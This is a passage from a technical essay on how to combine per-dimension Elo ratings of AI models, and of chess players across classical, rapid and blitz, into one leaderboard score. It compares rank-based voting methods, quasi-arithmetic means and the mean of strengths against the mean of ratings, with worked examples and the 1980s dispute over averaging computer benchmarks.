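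*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) ranks models across ten games with incompatible scoring scales, from board games to social games. It reduces each result to evidence about which model did better, so points from different games don't need a common unit. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model that balances the games, so that a game with many matches can't dominate. But the method loses information about the size of a victory if it counts a narrow win the same as a large one.

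### Using only the order of the models

If anchors disagree widely and nobody can estimate the noise, a builder can keep only each dimension's ranking of the models. Shifting or rescaling the ratings doesn't change the ranking, nor does any other conversion that keeps higher numbers higher. Combining the rankings is like holding an election in which the dimensions are voters and the models are candidates.

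The Borda count, a voting method, gives a model one point for each model it beats on each dimension. The Specialist and the Generalist get one point each and tie. The count ignores the size of their leads, which are 150 points for one and 250 for the other. Adding a third model can break the tie even if the original two models' ratings don't change. If the third model is rated 1350 on both dimensions, the Specialist beats both rivals on the first dimension but neither on the second, and gets 2 points. The Generalist gets 3 points and the third model gets 1.

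The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting method can avoid every problem of this kind. Arrow's theorem concerns methods that turn any set of individual orders of three or more candidates into one overall order. It shows that no such method can meet three conditions together:

- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the overall order.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two.
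- No single voter always decides the result.

The Borda count fails the second condition, as the example of the newcomer shows. Majority voting between pairs meets all three conditions but may not produce an order. Seven's chess players X, Y and Z form a cycle here too, because X ranks above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, each in two of the three formats.

The theorem applies to methods that use only the order of the models on each dimension. If the dimensions share a scale, a builder can average each model's ratings instead. This always ranks the models, with ties allowed. The mean meets the first and third conditions. It fails the second as stated because it also uses the size of the gaps between ratings, but the order of two models still depends only on their own ratings, so adding another model can't reverse it as long as those ratings stay fixed. This is a strong reason to look for a defensible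 common scale before turning to votes.

*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024), by Marc Lanctot, Kate Larson and colleagues, proposes a method for builders who can't find a common scale. It builds on the Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every other candidate in a one-on-one majority vote. Suppose that three dimensions rank the models A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three dimensions to two, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B has seven wins, two over A and five over C, while A has six. A Bradley-Terry fit to these results puts B first, because the fitted order follows total wins when every pair meets equally often.

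The Kemeny-Young method chooses the overall order that disagrees with the fewest pairwise results. In this example the order A, B, C conflicts with four results and B, A, C with five, so A comes first. Checking every order quickly becomes impractical, since 20 models have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders. Soft Condorcet Optimization instead gives each model a number θ and, for every result in which a beats b, adds a penalty of

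1 / (1 + e^((θ_a − θ_b)/τ))

The penalty rises smoothly from close to 0 when a's number is well above b's to close to 1 when it is well below, so a computer can reduce the total in small steps. With a small τ, the total approximates the number of disagreements. The penalty in a Bradley-Terry fit has no upper limit, so results that contradict the ratings by a wide margin affect that fit more. Soft Condorcet Optimization gives the highest number to a Condorcet winner if there is one, which Elo does not always do. The gaps between Soft Condorcet Optimization's numbers do not represent odds.

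Lanctot, Larson and colleagues tested the method on 865 sets of rankings from a public archive. On average, its orders were between 0 and 0.043 away from the Kemeny-Young order, where 0 means complete agreement and 1 means a complete reversal. In simulated tournaments, it recovered the true order better than several alternatives when at least 59% of the data was missing. It also came closest to the best order on held-out results from 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, played by 52,958 people.

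These tests support using the method as an approximation to Kemeny-Young, but they don't show that a leaderboard should use the Kemeny-Young order. In the five-dimension example, A is best on three dimensions and worst on two, while B is never worse than second. Someone building a leaderboard to find a reliable all-rounder could reasonably put B first.

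## Requirements of scale calibration and consistency under regrouping

Once the ratings share a scale, a builder needs a formula for combining them. The builder can list the properties that any acceptable formula must have and work out which formulas have them all, rather than compare formulas one by one. Arrow took this approach to rankings and proved that no method meets all his conditions. For ratings on a common scale, many formulas meet the four requirements below, and adding a fifth leaves only one family.

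Suppose a model has ratings R_1, …, R_n on n dimensions, with positive stated weights λ_1, …, λ_n. We write C_λ(R_1, …, R_n) for its combined rating.

### Calibration, continuity and monotonicity

Scale calibration requires that, for every rating r and all weights,

C_λ(r, r, …, r) = r

The Generalist must therefore get 1550. The sum fails this requirement because it gives 3100. If all models have ratings on the same dimensions, the sum ranks them in the same order as the average does, but the gaps between sums no longer correspond to the right odds. A model with 1600 on both dimensions beats one with 1500 on both in 64% of comparisons on either dimension. Their sums differ by 200 points, which would predict 76%.

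Continuity requires that a small change in a rating or a weight changes the combined rating only slightly. Every rating has a margin of error, and a formula with jumps can turn a small error into a large difference in the combined rating. Suppose a leaderboard gives a 50-point bonus to models that reach 1500 on every dimension. A model whose lowest rating is 1499 would gain the whole bonus if a few more votes raised that rating by a point.

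Monotonicity requires that a better rating on one dimension never lowers the combined rating. Seven requires a strict version, in which a better rating always raises it. Some plausible formulas fail even the weaker version. For example, a builder might reward consistency by subtracting the standard deviation of a model's ratings from their mean. A model with 1500 on three dimensions would get 1500. If one of those ratings rose to 1800, the mean would rise to 1600, but the standard deviation would rise from 0 to 141 and the combined rating would fall to 1459, so the developer could move up the leaderboard by making the model worse on that dimension.

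Calibration and monotonicity together keep the combined rating between the model's lowest and highest ratings. Raising every rating to the highest can't lower the combined rating, and calibration then makes it equal to the highest, so the original combined rating can't exceed the highest. According to *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009), Augustin-Louis Cauchy defined a mean by this property alone in 1821. The property is too weak to determine how a leaderboard should combine ratings, since the minimum, the maximum and the median all have it.

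### Consistency under regrouping

Many leaderboards sort their tests into categories and publish a score for each category as well as an overall score. Consistency under regrouping requires the overall score to be the same whether the builder combines all the tests at once or combines each category first. Each category has to carry the summed weight of its members. For three dimensions, with the first two in one group, the requirement is

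C_(λ1, λ2, λ3)(R_1, R_2, R_3) = C_(λ1+λ2, λ3)( C_(λ1, λ2)(R_1, R_2), R_3 )

The same must hold for any number of dimensions and any division into groups. Readers can then recalculate the overall score from the published category scores and weights, and the builder can't change the ranking just by moving a test from one category to another.

A common mistake is to forget the summed weights. Suppose a model has ratings of 1600 and 1600 on two coding tests and 1300 on a mathematics test. The average of the three is 1500. If the builder first averages the coding tests, which gives 1600, and then averages the two categories, the result is 1450. Giving the coding category a weight of 2 and mathematics a weight of 1 restores the original figure:

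(2 × 1600 + 1 × 1300) / 3 = 1500

The difference can change the ranking. A rival rated 1480 on all three tests averages 1480 either way, so it is 20 points behind the first model in one calculation and 30 points ahead in the other. Averaging strengths instead of ratings doesn't avoid the problem, because the first model then gets 1544 when the three tests count equally but 1508 when the two categories do.

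A builder may still want coding and mathematics to count equally. The stated weights for the three tests should then be 1, 1 and 2, which give the right average of 1450 however the tests are grouped. It is a mistake to state equal weights for the tests and then weight the categories equally.

Three useful properties follow from regrouping and the other requirements:

- **Splitting a dimension into identical parts changes nothing.** If a coding test with weight 2 becomes two tests with weight 1 each and the same rating, the builder can regroup them. Calibration gives the group the original rating, and the summed weight is 2 again. Adding a duplicate test without dividing the weight does change the result, which is why near-duplicate benchmarks matter when choosing weights.
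- **The order of the dimensions doesn't matter.** Seven proves this by treating each dimension as a group of one and listing the groups in a new order. Each weight has to move with its rating.
- **Only the ratios of the weights matter.** Weights of 2 and 1 give the same result as 200 and 100.

Seven proves the last property by copying the dimensions. Take two dimensions with weights 2 and 1, and three copies of each. Grouping the copies by dimension gives the original two ratings with weights 6 and 3. Grouping them into three complete sets gives three equal combined ratings, and calibration requires equal ratings to combine to that same rating. Weights of 6 and 3 must therefore give the same result as 2 and 1. The same argument works for any whole-number multiple. Applying it twice covers fractions, and continuity covers all other multiples. A builder can therefore divide each weight by the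 total without changing the result. Below, w_i is the resulting share, λ_i / Σλ.

### Formulas that fail one requirement

Seven shows that consistency under regrouping and scale calibration are separate requirements. It gives two artificial rules, both continuous and strictly monotonic, that each meet one requirement and fail the other.

The rule that fails regrouping averages strengths when there are one or two dimensions, but averages ratings when there are three or more. Take equal weights and ratings of 0, 400 and 400. Combining all three at once gives 800/3, or about 267. If the builder starts with the first two, their strengths of 1 and 10 average 5.5. Combining this group with the third dimension gives a strength of

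(2 × 5.5 + 1 × 10) / 3 = 7

This converts to a rating of 400 × log10 7, or about 338. The two routes differ by 71 points, even though every group has the correct weight. A real leaderboard would have the same problem if it averaged strengths within categories and ratings between them.

The rule that fails calibration averages strengths and adds a bonus:

strength = Σ w_i · 10^(R_i/400) + η · H(w), where H(w) = −Σ w_i · ln w_i

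H(w) is the Shannon entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, and η is any positive constant. With η = 1,000 and two equal weights, the bonus is 693. This raises the strength of the Generalist, which is rated 1550 on both dimensions, from 7,499 to 8,192 and gives it a combined rating of 1565.

This rule is consistent under regrouping because the entropy of all the weights equals the entropy between groups plus the average entropy within them. With four equal dimensions, the bonus is η · ln 4. If the builder combines them in pairs, each pair's strength includes a bonus of η · ln 2, and combining the pairs adds another η · ln 2, for the same total. But splitting a dimension into identical parts increases the bonus, so the splitting property depends on calibration as well as consistency under regrouping.

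Medians and rank-based totals are more realistic candidates. Suppose a leaderboard has nine equally weighted tests, three in each of three subjects. Model A is rated 1600, 1600 and 1300 in each of the first two subjects, and 1300 on all three tests in the third. Model B is rated 1450 on every test.

| Rule | All nine tests at once | Each subject first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratings | A 1433, B 1450 | A 1433, B 1450 |
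| Median | A 1300, B 1450 | A 1600, B 1450 |
| Number of wins | A 4, B 5 | A 2, B 1 |

The median is calibrated, and raising a rating never lowers it. But regrouping raises A's median by 300 points and reverses the ranking. The median also fails strict monotonicity, since raising all four of A's 1600 ratings to 2000 would leave its median at 1300.

Counting wins fails in the same way as an election by districts, where a candidate can win most districts with a minority of the votes. The builder can avoid this reversal by carrying forward the number of tests won in each subject instead of naming one winner per subject. Even then, a count of wins isn't on the Elo scale, and it jumps when A's rating on a test moves from 1449 to 1451. Like the Borda count, it also depends on which other models are on the leaderboard.

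### The Kolmogorov-Nagumo theorem

Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently found the general solution in 1930, in papers titled *Sur la notion de la moyenne* and *Über eine Klasse der Mittelwerte*. Bruno de Finetti's *Sul concetto di media* followed in 1931. Their theorem concerns equal weights and says that a rule meeting the requirements must have the form

C(R_1, …, R_n) = φ⁻¹( (φ(R_1) + … + φ(R_n)) / n )

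Here φ is a continuous function that either always rises or always falls, and φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The rule applies φ to each rating, takes the ordinary average, and applies φ⁻¹ to that average. This gives the mean of ratings if φ(R) = R and the mean of strengths if φ(R) = 10^(R/400).

Kolmogorov's version of the regrouping condition replaces every member of a group with the group's combined rating, so the number of items stays the same. *Barycentrically associative and preassociative functions* (2014) points out that this makes calibration unnecessary as a separate assumption. Suppose a group of items all rated r has a combined rating of a. Replacing each r with a must leave the result unchanged, and strict monotonicity allows that only if a = r. Seven's version merges the group into a single item, which is why the entropy bonus can satisfy it without being calibrated.

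Continuity in the ratings also need not be assumed. Kiss and Shulman (2026) proved in *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity* that the rule is continuous if it is strictly monotonic, ignores the order of the items and meets Kolmogorov's condition.

The proof builds the function φ from combinations of two fixed ratings, for example 1000 and 2000:

1. Imagine a model rated 2000 on a share z of equally weighted dimensions and 1000 on the rest. Let ψ(z) be its combined rating, so ψ(0) = 1000 and ψ(1) = 2000.
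2. One dimension out of two gives the same result as two out of four, because splitting dimensions into identical parts changes nothing. The value ψ(z) therefore depends only on the share. By strict monotonicity, it rises as z rises.
3. Take two models with shares y and z, each on the same number of dimensions. Pooling all their dimensions gives a share of (y + z)/2. By regrouping, combining the ratings ψ(y) and ψ(z) must give ψ((y + z)/2).
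4. The same argument works for any number of models. Shares therefore combine by ordinary averaging, and φ is the function that turns a rating back into its share.

Continuity extends the result from fractions to all shares between 0 and 1. A share of one half corresponds to a rating of 1500 under the mean of ratings and 1880 under the mean of strengths.

Elo ratings have no fixed upper or lower limit, so the theorem has to cover more than a bounded range such as 1000 to 2000. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book on the mathematics of measuring diversity, notes that Kolmogorov proved the theorem for bounded ranges and that the argument extends to all ranges.

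For unequal weights, the builder can repeat dimensions in proportion to their weights and use continuity for weights that aren't fractions. The rule becomes

C_λ(R_1, …, R_n) = φ⁻¹( Σ w_i · φ(R_i) )

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) directly proves a weighted version for combining experts' probability forecasts. A merged forecast's weight is the sum of its parts' weights, because the paper treats weight as the amount of evidence behind a forecast. The coding and mathematics example needs weights to be added in the same way.

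The theorem allows many choices of φ. One is the expected win rate against a fixed opponent rated 1500. Averaging these win rates and converting the average back to a rating meets all four requirements, and gives the Specialist 1500 and the Generalist 1550.

### Adding the same number to every rating

Under the win-rate rule, adding the same number of points to every rating can change which model ranks higher, and the four requirements don't exclude this weakness. Suppose a third model has 1480 on both dimensions, 20 points below the Specialist's combined rating. If every rating rises by 400 points but the reference opponent stays at 1500, the Specialist wins 96.9% and 76.0% of comparisons with the opponent, and its combined rating is 1822. The third model's combined rating is 1880, which puts it ahead, although the gap between the two models hasn't changed on either dimension.

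To prevent this, a builder can require that adding δ to every rating also adds δ to the combined rating:

C_λ(R_1 + δ, …, R_n + δ) = C_λ(R_1, …, R_n) + δ

This suits Elo scales, since their zero is arbitrary and shouldn't affect which model comes first.

The requirement leaves only two kinds of φ. Two functions produce the same average for all ratings only if one is a constant multiple of the other plus a constant. If shifting the ratings doesn't affect how they combine, φ(R + δ) and φ(R) must be related in this way:

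φ(R + δ) = α · φ(R) + β

The numbers α and β may depend on δ but not on R. Over successive steps of δ points, each change in φ is therefore α times the one before. If α is always 1, equal steps in rating produce equal changes in φ, and φ is a straight line. Otherwise the changes grow or shrink by a constant ratio, and φ is an exponential curve.

Pasteczka (2014) gives a full proof in *Scales of quasi-arithmetic means determined by invariance property* and notes that others had proved the result many times before. Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya give an equivalent result in their 1934 book *Inequalities*, identifying the averages that scale in proportion to the numbers being averaged. This applies to ratings because adding δ to every rating multiplies every strength by the same number.

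On the Elo scale, the remaining rules form a family with a single parameter, p:

C(R_1, …, R_n) = (400/p) · log10( Σ w_i · 10^(p·R_i/400) )

At p = 1 this is the mean of strengths. The formula isn't defined at p = 0. As p approaches 0, the exponential curve becomes almost straight over the range of the ratings, so the result approaches the mean of ratings. As p grows, the highest rating dominates the sum, so the combined rating approaches the maximum. For large negative p it approaches the minimum.

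The minimum and maximum are calibrated and consistent under regrouping, but improving a dimension that isn't the lowest or highest has no effect on them. They also don't depend on the size of the nonzero weights. A dimension with 0.1% of the weight can set the minimum as easily as one with 50%, but it is excluded if its weight becomes 0.

*Entropy and Diversity* proves that the family gains only the minimum and maximum if a better rating may leave the result unchanged but may not lower it. The median respects shifts and never falls when a rating rises, but it is not in this larger family, so it must fail regrouping, as it did with the nine tests.

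A builder could also require that multiplying every rating by a constant multiplies the combined rating by the same constant. Among finite values of p, only p = 0 meets this condition. With p = 1 and equal weights, ratings of 0 and 400 combine to 296, but doubling them to 0 and 800 gives 681 instead of 592. For two dimensions, *Explicit solutions of the invariance equation for means* (2015) cites a more general result that any mean respecting both shifts and multiplication must be a weighted average of the original numbers. The requirement is useful for an index whose unit is arbitrary, but the unit of an Elo scale is not arbitrary.

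With equal weights, the Generalist gets 1550 for every value of p, while the Specialist's combined rating can be anywhere between 1300 and 1700.

| p | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1300 | 1550 |
| −1 | 1404 | 1550 |
| 0 (mean of ratings) | 1500 | 1550 |
| 0.5 | 1555 | 1550 |
| 1 (mean of strengths) | 1596 | 1550 |
| 2 | 1641 | 1550 |
| Maximum | 1700 | 1550 |

The two models tie when p is about 0.45. Seven's additional requirement concerns how much a point on a strong dimension should count relative to a point on a weak one. It selects p = 1, which puts the Specialist ahead.

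## Averaging ratings or averaging strengths

A builder who accepts the requirements above still has to choose p, and the two main options rank different models first. The Generalist leads by 50 points under the mean of ratings (p = 0), but the Specialist leads by 46 under the mean of strengths (p = 1). Seven argues for the mean of strengths and proves that no other rule meets one further requirement.

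### How much a point on the stronger dimension counts

Seven calls this requirement marginal Elo-strength consistency. It concerns two dimensions with equal stated weights. If a model's ratings on them are x and y, then

(∂C/∂x) / (∂C/∂y) = E(x, y) / (1 − E(x, y)) = 10^((x − y)/400)

The left side divides the effect of a tiny rise in x on the combined rating by the effect of a tiny rise in y. The right side is the odds that a competitor rated x would beat one rated y. If the two ratings are equal, a point gained on either dimension raises the combined rating by the same amount. The Specialist's first rating is 400 points above its second, so the odds are ten to one, and a point gained on the first dimension must raise its combined rating ten times as much as a point gained on the second.

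For the family of rules with parameter p, the ratio is 10^(p(x − y)/400), so only p = 1 meets the requirement. The table shows what other values of p imply for the Specialist.

| p | Value of a point on its stronger dimension, relative to a point on its weaker one | Predicted win rate against the Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1 | 30.1% |
| 0 (mean of ratings) | 1 | 42.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 50.7% |
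| 1 (mean of strengths) | 10 | 56.6% |
| 2 | 100 | 62.8% |

Seven describes the other values of p as different assumptions about how far one dimension can substitute for another. At p = 1, a strong dimension can make up for almost any weakness. If the Specialist lost every comparison on the second dimension, its combined rating would fall only from 1596 to 1580, and it would still rank above the Generalist.

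Seven justifies the requirement on the grounds that Elo ratings are logarithmic. Averaging them directly gives a point gained at 1200 the same influence as a point gained at 2800, although the second gain is 10,000 times as large in units of strength. But both gains improve the odds against any given opponent by the same 0.58%. The difference in units of strength matters only if it makes sense to add strengths from different dimensions, which the requirement assumes. Seven presents the requirement as a way of choosing the scale for averaging, not as an additional model of who wins.

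### The theorem and its proof

Seven's theorem covers rules that meet this requirement as well as scale calibration, consistency under regrouping, and a smooth version of strict monotonicity and continuity. The only such rule is

C_λ(R_1, …, R_n) = 400 × log10( Σ λ_i · 10^(R_i/400) / Σ λ_i )

The proof starts with two equally weighted dimensions and works up to any number of dimensions with any weights:

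1. **Two equal weights.** Let q(R) = 10^(R/400) be the strength of a rating R. The marginal requirement fixes the ratio of the combined rating's two slopes at q(x) to q(y). The sum q(x) + q(y) has slopes in the same ratio. If x rises and y falls in such a way that the sum stays constant, the combined rating therefore stays constant too, so it depends only on the sum. Calibration then fixes its value. Two ratings of r have a sum of 2q(r) and must combine to r, so any other pair with that sum must also combine to r. The Specialist's strengths add up to 19,561, the same as those of a model rated 1596 on both dimensions.
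2. **Four, eight or more equal weights.** With four dimensions, regrouping lets Seven combine two pairs and then combine the results. Each step averages strengths, so the whole calculation does too. Repeating the argument covers eight dimensions, sixteen and every further power of two.
3. **Unequal weights.** For shares of 3/4 and 1/4, take four equally weighted dimensions, three of them copies of the first and one a copy of the second. Merging the copies gives weights of 3 and 1. The same method works for any fractions whose denominator is a power of two.
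4. **All other weights.** Such fractions can come as close as necessary to any share, such as 1/3. Continuity in the weights extends the formula to that share.
5. **The converse.** Seven checks that the formula meets every requirement and that no two sets of shares produce the same rule. For a model rated 400 on one dimension and 0 on the rest, the average strength is 1 + 9w, where w is the share of that one dimension. A different share would give a different result.

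The Kolmogorov-Nagumo theorem gives a shorter argument that doesn't need the earlier requirement about adding the same number to every rating. For a rule that averages φ(R), the ratio of the two slopes is φ′(x)/φ′(y). The marginal requirement makes φ′(x) proportional to 10^(x/400), so φ must be the Elo strength, apart from constants that don't affect the average.

Seven gives the mean of ratings as its example of a rule that meets every condition except the marginal requirement. Someone who prefers the mean of ratings can therefore accept the proof's reasoning but reject that requirement.

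### A contest that draws from a pool

Seven also interprets the formula through the choice rule of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its weight. Here the options are all the ratings of both models, and each rating has a weight of λ_i · 10^(R_i/400). One rating is chosen at random by this rule, and the model it belongs to wins.

In the running example, the four weights are the Elo strengths.

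| Rating in the pool | Weight | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist, first dimension | 17,783 | 51.5% |
| Specialist, second dimension | 1,778 | 5.1% |
| Generalist, first dimension | 7,499 | 21.7% |
| Generalist, second dimension | 7,499 | 21.7% |

The Specialist wins 56.6% of draws, exactly as its 46-point lead in combined rating predicts. Seven proves that if this lottery gives the right win probabilities for every pair, the combined rating must be the mean of strengths plus a constant, which calibration sets to zero.

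The lottery differs from a contest on a randomly chosen dimension, where the Specialist wins 44.8% of the time. Seven shows that the pooled prediction is also an average of the win rates on the separate dimensions, but that each dimension counts in proportion to the two models' total strength on it. The totals here are 25,282 and 9,277, so the first dimension gets 73% of the weight and the second 27%:

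0.73 × 70.3% + 0.27 × 19.2% = 56.6% (with unrounded weights)

If half of a company's requests fell in each dimension, the Generalist would win more often, even though the Specialist has the higher combined rating. These shares also change from one pair of models to the next, so they can't describe a fixed mix of work.

The mean of ratings predicts a win rate of 42.9% for the Specialist, which is closer to the actual 44.8%. It also corresponds to the geometric mean of the odds. The Specialist's odds of winning are 2.37 to 1 on the first dimension and 0.237 to 1 on the second. The square root of their product gives odds of 0.75 to 1, which is equivalent to the 50-point deficit between the mean ratings. With two equally likely dimensions, the model with the higher mean rating is also always the one more likely to win.

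### The chess example

In Seven's comparison of Carlsen and Gukesh, Carlsen's classical, rapid and blitz ratings of 2840, 2832 and 2869 combine to 2847.74, and Gukesh's ratings of 2732, 2692 and 2646 combine to 2693.52. The combined ratings give Carlsen a predicted win rate of 70.84%, nearly equal to the 70.83% predicted for a randomly chosen format.

This close match is only weak evidence for averaging strengths, because averaging the ratings gives a similar result. The mean ratings are 2847 and 2690, which make Carlsen a 71.2% favorite.

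Seven's list of the top twenty players is also almost the same under either rule. Using the mean of ratings would keep the first ten in the same order, except that Nodirbek Abdusattorov and Arjun Erigaisi would tie for fourth. None of the twenty would move more than two places relative to the others. Dubov's combined rating would change the most, from 2721 to 2711. He is 59th in the world at classical chess and 14th on Seven's list, but nearly all of that rise comes from including rapid and blitz rather than from the choice of rule.

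Seven released the paper as a draft for public comment. Seven leads the working group on the rules of the Total Chess World Championship Tour, a new series that combines the three formats, but the paper states that it doesn't represent the position of FIDE or of Norway Chess, FIDE's partner in the tour. FIDE's *Total Chess World Championship Tour Regulations* use no combined rating. They seed the top four players by standard (classical) rating and decide knockout matches by adding up points from games. A win is worth 1 point in blitz, 4 in rapid and 8 in a faster form of classical chess. A 24-player pilot opened in Budapest on November 10, 2026, and the first full season should begin in March 2027, according to Xinhua's *Carlsen tops opening blitz as Total Chess pilot tournament opens in Budapest* (2026).

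### When the choice of p matters

The players' ratings differ too little between formats for the choice of rule to have much effect. When a model's ratings are fairly close together, its combined rating is approximately

C ≈ mean + p × 0.00288 × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean, using the stated weights. The constant 0.00288 is ln(10)/800. A positive p adds a bonus for uneven ratings, and a negative p subtracts a penalty. The table gives the bonus at p = 1, where the spread is the standard deviation of the ratings. The exact figures are for two equally weighted ratings.

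| Spread of the ratings | Approximate bonus | Exact bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 50 points | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| 100 points | 28.8 | 27.3 |
| 200 points | 115.1 | 96.1 |

The Specialist's ratings have a spread of 200 points, and its bonus of 96 more than makes up for the 50-point difference between the means. The approximation overestimates the bonus at such wide spreads, so a builder should use the full formula.

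Two models with equally uneven ratings get about the same bonus, so the choice of p hardly affects their order. A model with a lower mean rating can overtake a rival under the mean of strengths only if its ratings are uneven enough that its extra bonus exceeds the gap between their mean ratings. In Arena's November 2026 ratings for mathematics and creative writing, Claude Fable 5.1 has a spread of 19 points and Claude Fable 5.2 a spread of 8. Averaging the two ratings directly puts Claude Fable 5.2 ahead by 6 points, and averaging their strengths puts it ahead by 5.

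A builder can make the same check on a whole leaderboard by calculating the ranking at p = 0 and p = 1. If the order is the same, the builder can use the simpler mean of ratings without changing the ranking. If some models change places, the builder needs a reason for the choice of p, because those models' developers and users will want to know why the order changed.

### The effect of moving one dimension's zero

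The most serious objection to the mean of strengths is that the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Suppose the builder sets the anchor on the second dimension 400 points higher. Every model's second rating rises by 400, so the Specialist now has 1700 and 1700, and the Generalist has 1550 and 1950. Every gap on that dimension stays the same, so no comparison between models could reveal the shift, but the combined ratings change.

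| Rule | Original ratings | With 400 added to every second rating |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (mean of strengths) | Specialist leads by 46 | Generalist leads by 146 |
| p = 0 (mean of ratings) | Generalist leads by 50 | Generalist leads by 50 |
| p = −1 | Generalist leads by 146 | Specialist leads by 46 |

*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, points out that if every player improves by the same amount, the ratings don't show it, because the gaps between their ratings stay the same. Likewise, if every model improved equally at coding, the coding ratings would not show it.

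Under the mean of strengths, adding δ points to every rating on one dimension multiplies the strengths on it by 10^(δ/400), which affects the ranking in the same way as multiplying the dimension's weight by that number. Setting a dimension's zero so that its ratings are all 400 points higher therefore makes the dimension ten times as important. A builder who has published equal weights may have given one dimension far more influence without realizing it. Under the mean of ratings, the same shift adds an equal number of points to every model's combined rating, so the gaps between models stay the same.

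A much smaller shift is enough to change the result. Raising each model's second rating by 102 points makes the Specialist and the Generalist tie under the mean of strengths. Anchoring Arena's web development ratings to Claude Fable 5 and to Granite 4.1 8B gave zeros 254 points apart.

#### Rankings that don't depend on the zero

In measurement theory, the study of what numbers on a scale represent, a statement is meaningful if switching to another acceptable scale never changes whether it is true (Roberts, 2009, *Measurement of Pollution*). "Today's high was five percent higher than yesterday's" is not meaningful, because it can be true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius. "I weigh 1,000 times as much as the Statue of Liberty" is meaningful, because it is false in every unit. If each dimension has its own arbitrary zero, "the Specialist ranks above the Generalist" is not meaningful under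 the mean of strengths.

A rule that is calibrated, treats two dimensions alike, and gives a ranking that doesn't depend on where either dimension's zero is set must give each model its mean rating. For example, the Specialist is rated (1700, 1300) and another model is rated (1500, 1500). Adding 200 to both second ratings gives (1700, 1500) and (1500, 1700). These are the same ratings in a different order, so the models must tie. Moving the zero can't create or break a tie, so they must also tie at their original ratings. Calibration gives the second model 1500, so the Specialist must also get 1500, its mean rating. The same argument works for any two ratings.

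Mathematicians have proved more general results. János Aczél and Fred Roberts, in *On the possible merging functions* (1989), examined which ways of combining several judgments are permissible for different types of scale. In many cases only the arithmetic mean qualifies, and in even more cases only the geometric mean. Roberts's slides give the two cases that apply here:

- If the inputs share a unit but have independent zeros, and the output is on the same type of scale, the rule must be a weighted sum plus a constant. Adding calibration and equal treatment of the dimensions leaves only the arithmetic mean. Elo ratings are inputs of this type, since 400 points mean ten-to-one odds on every dimension.
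- If the inputs are positive quantities with independent units, and the output is also such a quantity, a continuous rule must multiply powers of the inputs. The same two conditions then leave only the geometric mean. Elo strengths are inputs of this type, because moving a dimension's zero multiplies all its strengths by a constant.

Both results give the same rule, because the geometric mean of strengths converts back to the arithmetic mean of ratings. *Determining merged relative scores* gives a similar theorem for builders who need only a ranking. If no separate rescaling of the strengths changes the order of two models, a continuous rule must rank them by a product of powers of their strengths, which is the same as ranking by a weighted sum of ratings.

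These theorems assume that the dimensions share a unit. Noisy votes on one dimension can shrink the rating gaps between models on that dimension, which can still change how the models rank by mean rating.

### The dispute over computer benchmarks

Computer engineers argued over the same choice in the 1980s. To compare machines across several test programs, they often divided each machine's result on a program by a reference machine's result, then averaged the ratios. Changing the reference machine multiplies all the ratios on a program by a constant, just as moving an anchor multiplies all the strengths on a dimension.

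Fleming and Wallace's *How not to lie with statistics* (1986) warned that arithmetic averages of such ratios lead to mistaken conclusions and recommended the geometric mean. Roberts repeats their example of three systems, R, M and Z, on five benchmarks:

| Average and reference system | R | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, relative to R | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Arithmetic mean, relative to M | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
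| Geometric mean, relative to R | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Geometric mean, relative to M | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Z has the highest arithmetic mean when R is the reference system, but R has the highest when M is the reference. The geometric mean ranks R first with either reference and, apart from rounding, keeps the ratios between the systems the same.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Smith argued that total time is the right measure because the purpose of a computer is to finish a given amount of work quickly. Smith compared three computers on two programs of 100 million operations each. The table gives their speeds in millions of operations per second.

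| Measure | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the first program (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Time on the second program (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total time (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean of speeds (p = 1) | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean of speeds (p = 0) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean of speeds (p = −1) | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The arithmetic mean puts Computer 1 far ahead, although it takes 25 times as long as Computer 3 to finish both programs. The geometric mean correctly puts Computer 3 first but ties the other two, despite a ninefold difference in their total times. Only the harmonic mean agrees with total time. It averages the reciprocals of the speeds and then takes the reciprocal of the result. To avoid the problem of the reference machine, Smith added up the times before dividing by the reference machine's total.

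A leaderboard that has only Elo ratings can't follow that advice. A computer's running times on two programs add up to the time its user waits, but a model's strengths in coding and writing are relative to an anchor and don't add up to anything a user could observe. Smith's example still shows that consistency isn't enough. If a leaderboard's builder has a measurable total, such as the cost or time of a fixed set of jobs, the combined score should follow that total rather than a mean chosen for its mathematical properties.

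In *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance*, John later narrowed the dispute by basing the choice of mean on how the quantities combine in practice. Arithmetic and harmonic means suit quantities that add up, such as running times, while geometric means suit quantities that multiply, such as the gains of successive stages in an amplifier. John also showed that the arithmetic and harmonic means agree if each has the right weights. In one example, five programs run a total of 2,000 million instructions in 10 seconds, an overall speed of 200 million per second. An arithmetic mean of the programs' speeds weighted by running time gives 200, and so does a harmonic mean weighted by the number of instructions. The unweighted arithmetic and harmonic means are 190 and 132.

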